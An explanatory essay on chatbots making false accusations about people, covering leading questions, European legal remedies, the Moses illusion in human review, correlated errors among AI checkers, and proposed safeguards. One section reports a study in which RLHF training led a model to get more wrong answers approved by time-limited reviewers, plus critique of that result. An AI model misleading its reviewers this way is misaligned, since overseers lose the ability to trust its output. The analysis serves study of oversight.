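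The experiment shows that a model can treat a detail as real merely because the user mentioned it. Its figures don't show how often a current model would accept an accusation against a person, because the models tested are old and a nonexistent blood test is harder to recognize as false than many other premises. The Apertus models, for example, almost always denied a made-up lawsuit, except in Serbian.

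An accusation that answers a leading question is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears without prompting. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Edmund Tarrowby is an embezzler. She could ask a chatbot "Who is Edmund Tarrowby?" or "Did Edmund Tarrowby embezzle money?" Suppose also that the chatbot behaves like this:

| | "Who is he?" | "Did he embezzle money?" |
|---|---|---|
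| Accuses an actual embezzler | 60% | 90% |
| Accuses an innocent bookkeeper | 3% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio of an accusation | 20 | 2 |
| Probability of embezzlement after an accusation | 51% | 10% |

The second question exposes more embezzlers, but it also produces 15 times as many false accusations. An employer who asks it and treats the answer like an unprompted accusation will think Tarrowby is probably guilty, when the evidence supports only a 10 percent chance of guilt.

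### The right to accurate data

The publisher could not use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, because the GDPR protects only human beings. A person in the publisher's position can complain to a data protection authority without suing. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate in view of the purpose for which an organization uses it. People can ask the organization to correct inaccurate data and, in some circumstances, to erase it.

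The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to apply these rules to ChatGPT. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could not block it from answers to prompts containing his name without blocking everything else about him too. The complaint asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to make the company comply with the man's request for a copy of his data, and to impose a fine. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025.

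OpenAI's answer has some merit. A model that makes up a new date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai's birthday, may not contain any particular wrong date for an engineer to correct. That explains why OpenAI could not edit the date like a database entry, but the company could still train the model to decline such questions or have it look up the answer.

In March 2025, noyb filed the complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as a murderer. It asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop producing inaccurate results about him. ChatGPT no longer told the story once it could search the web, but noyb argued that this was not enough because the false information could remain inside the model. An authority could test this by having OpenAI turn off search and ask the model about Holmen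 several hundred times. If the model never repeated the murder story, that would be good evidence that he was safe from that story, though not from other false ones.

One complaint concerns a wrong birthday and the other an invented murder. A wrong birthday damages nobody's reputation, so defamation law would not cover it, but it is just as inaccurate.

### What each route requires

| | Injunction, as in Munich | GDPR accuracy complaint |
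|---|---|---|
| Falsity | Google must show that a seriously damaging fact is true; otherwise the claimant must show that it is false | The data must be inaccurate for the purpose of its use |
| Attribution | The statement must be the company's own, or the company must have contributed to it | The company must be responsible for processing the data |
| Belief by a reader | Not required | Not required |
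| Fault | Not required | Not required for a correction, but required for a fine |
| Harm | The statement must infringe the claimant's rights, usually by damaging a reputation | Not required for a correction, but required for compensation |

Plausibility doesn't directly affect whether a statement is legally false under either route, but it can make a falsehood harder to disprove, especially for a claimant who must prove that something never happened. The Munich rule on damaging facts removes much of this difficulty. Under the GDPR, a dispute is more likely to be about ChatGPT's purpose. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT exists to produce text rather than report facts, but that argument is weak when someone has asked who a person is and the answer reads like a biography.

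If a court asks how a typical user understands an AI answer, as both German courts did, the answer's plausibility could affect whether the court attributes it to Google. An ordinary-sounding accusation with a link beside it looks like a summary of something on the web. On the Berlin judges' reasoning, Google could therefore be less responsible for a believable invention than for a bizarre one. The Munich judges avoided this result by checking whether the linked pages contained the accusation.

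Neither a German lawsuit nor a GDPR complaint requires evidence that a reader believed the falsehood. But a German court has to decide how a reasonable audience would understand a statement, so a lawsuit over the statement that Tarrowby is a sturgeon would probably fail because readers would see it as a joke. Under the GDPR, the statement could be inaccurate even if every reader saw it that way.

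European law differs from American law most in its rules on fault. Actual malice is harder to prove when a falsehood is believable, but a German claimant seeking an injunction doesn't have to prove it, and neither does someone requesting a correction under the GDPR.

Plausibility matters most for harm, because a person is more likely to lose a job or a customer over a believable accusation. Greater harm could increase compensation, but the Munich publisher asked only for an injunction. The injunction can keep the accusations from coming back, but it does not provide compensation for any sales lost while the overviews were online.

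## The Moses question and the checking of model output

In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two," although they know that Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. People who review language model output could make the same kind of error, approving a false statement even though they know the fact that disproves it.

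Erickson and Mattson told participants that some of the questions might be distorted. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that participants still gave the expected answer to the four distorted questions 52.3 percent of the time, despite knowing the right names. When participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" true or false, they missed the distortion 26.5 percent of the time. Nobody gave the expected answer when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

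The illusion weakens as the substitute fits less well, from Moses at one end to Nixon at the other. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of these experiments. In a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, participants missed 29 percent of closely related substitutes and 16 percent of more distant ones. In a later Dutch study, the corresponding rates were about 25 and 10 percent.

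People might notice that Moses is the wrong name and still answer "two" out of politeness, since they can tell what the question means. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. The students still chose the expected answer to 49 percent of the distorted questions. Some may not have known the right name, since other students at the university could supply it only about 70 percent of the time. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

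A common explanation is that people compare a sentence with what they remember and stop once enough of it matches. Moses, the ark and the animals all belong in the Old Testament. ChatGPT's false answer about Brian Hood was similar, since it got the company, the bribes and the dates right and only Hood's role wrong. The whistleblower and the offender are both central to the story, so a reviewer who had once read about the case could easily miss the error. A reviewer who reads that Edmund Tarrowby embezzled money is even less likely to notice an error, because she remembers nothing about him that could conflict with the claim.

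Reviewers do better when something directs their attention to the right word. In a French-language experiment in Büttner's table, participants missed 34.1 percent of the false names in ordinary positions, but only 9.2 percent when the sentence opened by singling out the name, as in "It was Moses who." In another experiment, telling people to put accuracy ahead of speed lowered the misses from 32.9 to 18.3 percent, but they also rejected more sound questions. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* similarly reports that a hard-to-read font helped people notice the distortion but made them worse at answering undistorted questions. Some of the apparent improvement in checking therefore comes from a greater readiness to say that something is wrong.

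### Which false answers readers catch

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 people answers that three language models had written to general questions. Some answers were true, and others contained a minor or a major error that the researchers had asked the models to add. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran a search themselves. They rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

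| | True answer | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with minor errors only 0.32 points lower than true ones. Search results roughly doubled that gap, to 0.62 or 0.74 points, but people still rated the answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale. Participants who enjoy analytical thinking were better only at spotting major errors. A small change to a true answer usually leaves it plausible, although the size of an error is not the same as its fit with expectation.

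About nine in ten of the searches found a correct answer, but a search for a private bookkeeper would probably find nothing about embezzlement either way. An earlier experiment by Nahar and others found that warnings can also help people tell invented answers from true ones.

Users often rely on how an answer sounds. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68 percent of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58 percent of those named poor quality as the main sign. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense." People can describe only the hallucinations they noticed, so the survey can't show how many well-written, ordinary-seeming ones they believed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research in which the style and length of an explanation affected users' confidence regardless of its quality.

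Human review can work very well when the reviewer knows the facts. *For the record*, a paper on dictation tools in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Doctors who check such notes have usually just seen the patient, but they may find omissions especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

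### Training on what people approve

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers the reward model scores highly. If raters accept falsehoods that sound right, this training could encourage the model to write such falsehoods.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and gave reviewers three minutes to judge each answer. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent after training. With another, it rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The model's accuracy barely changed.

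The result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When they repeated one of the experiments with a newer model and the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the problem disappeared. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on approval can in principle teach a model to mislead.

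Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They are better evidence of what can happen when a grader has no source to check an answer against and the model has too little information to answer correctly.

### Models that check models

Using another model to check output is cheap, so many companies do it. Early models were very prone to the Moses illusion. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 missed the error in 72 percent of such questions, including one that placed Barcelona's Sagrada Familia in Madrid.

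*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) describes a test with false sentences meant to seem true, such as one that changed a person's birthplace from Scotland to Ireland. GPT-4 Turbo caught 23.3 percent of them when it answered immediately and 58.4 percent when it first reasoned step by step. Newer models would probably catch more. The test included no absurd falsehoods, so it doesn't show how much plausibility contributed to the misses.

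*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models detect false medical answers of different difficulty. It scored them from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines how many false answers a model catches with how often the answers it flags are false. GPT-4o scored 0.844 on the easy answers and 0.625 on the hard ones. This difference is partly built in, because the researchers called an answer hard if it had fooled all three models they used as a filter. Another model caught 76.6 percent of fabricated studies and statistics but only 54 percent of incomplete answers. The researchers' example of an incomplete answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria," which is true, so a model could reasonably have passed it.

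Simpler detectors measure how similar an answer is to other text. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), one such detector was right 96.6 percent of the time on HaluEval, a standard collection of hallucinations, but only 72 to 73 percent on believable falsehoods written by people or by a model. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) also concludes that similarity misses believable errors, but its detectors failed on HaluEval itself, flagging every sound answer as false. The papers therefore disagree about whether HaluEval contains believable falsehoods.

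A model judge without references may just look for what is surprising. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes the instructions for one such judge, which list "suspiciously specific details" and contradictions of widely known facts as warning signs. The claim that Tarrowby embezzled money contains neither. The instructions also mention plausible fabrications, but a judge that sees only the question and the answer can't tell a plausible fabrication from a plausible fact.

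Adding a second model helps less if both make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims that two checkers both accept as:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, 4 percent of false claims get past both. That share rises to 8.2 percent with a correlation of 0.26 and to 9.8 percent with a correlation of 0.36.

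Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations when they read the verdicts of 15 open models from the models' internal activity. The higher was for pairs from the same model family and the lower for pairs from different families. The actual shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when they read the verdicts another way. Choosing a checker from a different company is therefore a weak safeguard.

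Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. A panel of *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. They ran five open models with two kinds of prompt each, and the resulting ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time on one test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance and were together equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors.

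None of these studies sorted the shared errors by how expected they were. Shared expectations could explain these errors, but so could questions that are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured using the weaker models, the correlation among the strongest models hardly changed on one test and fell a little on another.

### What a reviewer leaves behind

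Suppose a model has made 100 false statements, 80 of which fit expectations. A reviewer who relies on her sense of what sounds wrong catches 20 percent of those and 90 percent of the others:

| | Fit expectations | Do not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements before review | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Caught | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Remaining | 64 | 2 | 66 |

After the review, two thirds of the falsehoods remain, and 97 percent of those fit expectations, compared with 80 percent before. The review removes nine in ten of the odd errors, so a reader who judges the text by the odd errors she notices will think it has improved more than it has. The developer may also be misled, because more than half of the errors the reviewer reports are odd ones, which makes outlandish claims look like the model's main problem.

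The gap between 20 and 90 percent is wider than the gap found in the Moses experiments. At the rates van Oostendorp and de Mul found, the reviewer would miss 29 percent of the falsehoods that fit expectations and 16 percent of the others. About 26 falsehoods would remain, and 88 percent of them would fit expectations. But the participants in that study knew the right answers, which reviewers usually don't when the claims are about strangers.

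A second reviewer with the same habits would reduce the 66 remaining falsehoods to about 51 if her misses were unrelated to the first reviewer's, but she might catch none of them if both trusted the same stereotypes.

### Counting an expectation twice

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that Tarrowby embezzled money. She asks a model that has no information about him but has learned that bookkeepers in trouble are usually embezzlers, and it answers that he embezzled. It would have given this answer whether or not he was guilty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 0.2. If she instead treats the answer like a report from a fairly reliable colleague, with a likelihood ratio of 9, her estimate rises to 0.69. The same expectation about bookkeepers led the model to make the claim and makes the claim sound natural to her, so she has counted that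 expectation twice, first in her own estimate and again in the model's answer.

Real models know something about some people. Let *k* be the probability that the model has retained the truth about a person, and *g* the probability that it makes this accusation when it has not. Then:

likelihood ratio = [*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*] ÷ [(1 − *k*) × *g*]

The same arithmetic separated memory from guessing in the recognition experiments. If *g* is 0.6, the employer should end up here:

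| Probability that the model has retained the truth | Likelihood ratio | Probability of embezzlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.80 |

An odd accusation from the same model is stronger evidence. Suppose the model has a 0.1 probability of having retained the truth and, when it hasn't, would invent a poaching conviction for only one bookkeeper in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is then about 112, which raises the probability of poaching from 0.001 to 0.10. Poaching is still unlikely, but it is worth searching the records, which might show that the conviction belongs to someone with a similar name.

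An employer who relies on a reviewer's approval can count the same expectation a third time. The reviewer in the screening example passes 80 percent of the falsehoods that fit her expectations. If she passes 95 percent of true statements of the same kind, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A "human-reviewed" label should therefore raise the employer's estimate only from 0.20 to 0.23.

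### What could work better

A better check has to depend on something other than how natural a claim sounds. Five remedies differ a good deal in what they cost and how well researchers have tested them:

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the most damaging claims first | Time to look up every accusation | Mostly indirect | Less serious errors |
| Require a source for every accusation | Some true accusations disappear | Good for checking against references | False claims that a source repeats |
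| Decline to answer about private people | Lost answers | Some, from tests of refusal | Errors about people the system takes for public figures |
| Recheck without showing the answer | Nearly twice the work | Indirect, from radiology | Errors that both checkers expect |
| Correct errors after a complaint | Low for the company, high for the victim | Mixed | Everything nobody reports |

The first two work well together because the first limits how many claims need a source. A reviewer can recognize an accusation without knowing whether it is true. Suppose a model has written 1,000 statements, including 60 accusations, 30 of them false. If four in five of the false accusations fit expectations, a reviewer who relies on surprise will miss about 20. If she instead looks up all 60, at ten minutes each, and catches 90 percent of the false ones, the work will take ten hours and leave only three.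 She will miss more errors such as wrong birthdays, but those do less damage.

Direct tests of this approach would be useful. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* describes a study that weighted errors in draft letters to cancer patients by severity. Doctors were less willing to recommend the system when those scores were worse, so the weights captured something they cared about. The study did not test whether reviewing the severe errors first would catch more of them. The Moses experiments suggest an easy addition, putting the name and the accusation at the front of the sentence, as in "It was Hood who went to jail."

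Reference material helps models check answers. When Pandit and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant medical knowledge, its score on the hard answers rose from 0.625 to 0.811. A program can also check whether a cited source exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports a large audit that counted scientific citations matching no known publication and compared their rate with the rate before language models, to allow for ordinary mistakes. The excess indicated that invented citations had entered the scientific record, so authors and reviewers must have let them through.

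A source that exists may not support the claim. Google's false statements about James Keene came with a link to a real Wikipedia page that did not contain them. The rule should require a passage that makes the accusation against this person, and the system should keep any "allegedly" from that passage. However, Nahar and colleagues cite research in which looking up misinformation online made people more likely to believe it.

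If no such passage exists and the person is private, the system can decline to answer. This may leave many questions unanswered. When Pandit and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option "not sure," its overall score rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34 percent of the items. That would be a serious loss in medicine, but it matters less for a bookkeeper's criminal record, since an employer has little legitimate use for an accusation without a source. The refusal should cover the accusation rather than the name, because OpenAI's filter on Hood's name also kept ChatGPT from telling people that he had exposed the bribery.

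In blind rechecking, a second person answers the question before seeing what the model wrote. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows why this might help. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced fell to 19.8 percent and the most experienced to 45.5 percent. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

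For Hood, the second checker should get the court records along with the question "What was his role in the bribery case?" Without the records, she may guess "offender" for the same reason the model did. A second model can do this work for much less money, but it may share the first one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues offer a cheap partial test that asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "Hood has a conviction" and "Hood has no conviction" must be wrong about one of them. This test exposed 30 to 78 percent of the falsehoods that both models in a pair had accepted. It can't expose a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

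Correcting errors only after someone complains costs a company the least, because the victims do the checking. This can work, since OpenAI's newest models are less likely than earlier ones to repeat errors that users have reported. But Copilot's accusations against Martin Bernklau came back within days. Waiting for complaints also does nothing for victims who never learn of the error.

A correction also has to reach the people who read the falsehood. A newspaper can print one for roughly the same readers, but a chatbot gives its answers in separate conversations. If the company keeps records of these conversations, it could search them for the false claim and notify the users who received it. Without such a notice, an employer who has already turned Tarrowby down has no reason to ask about him again.
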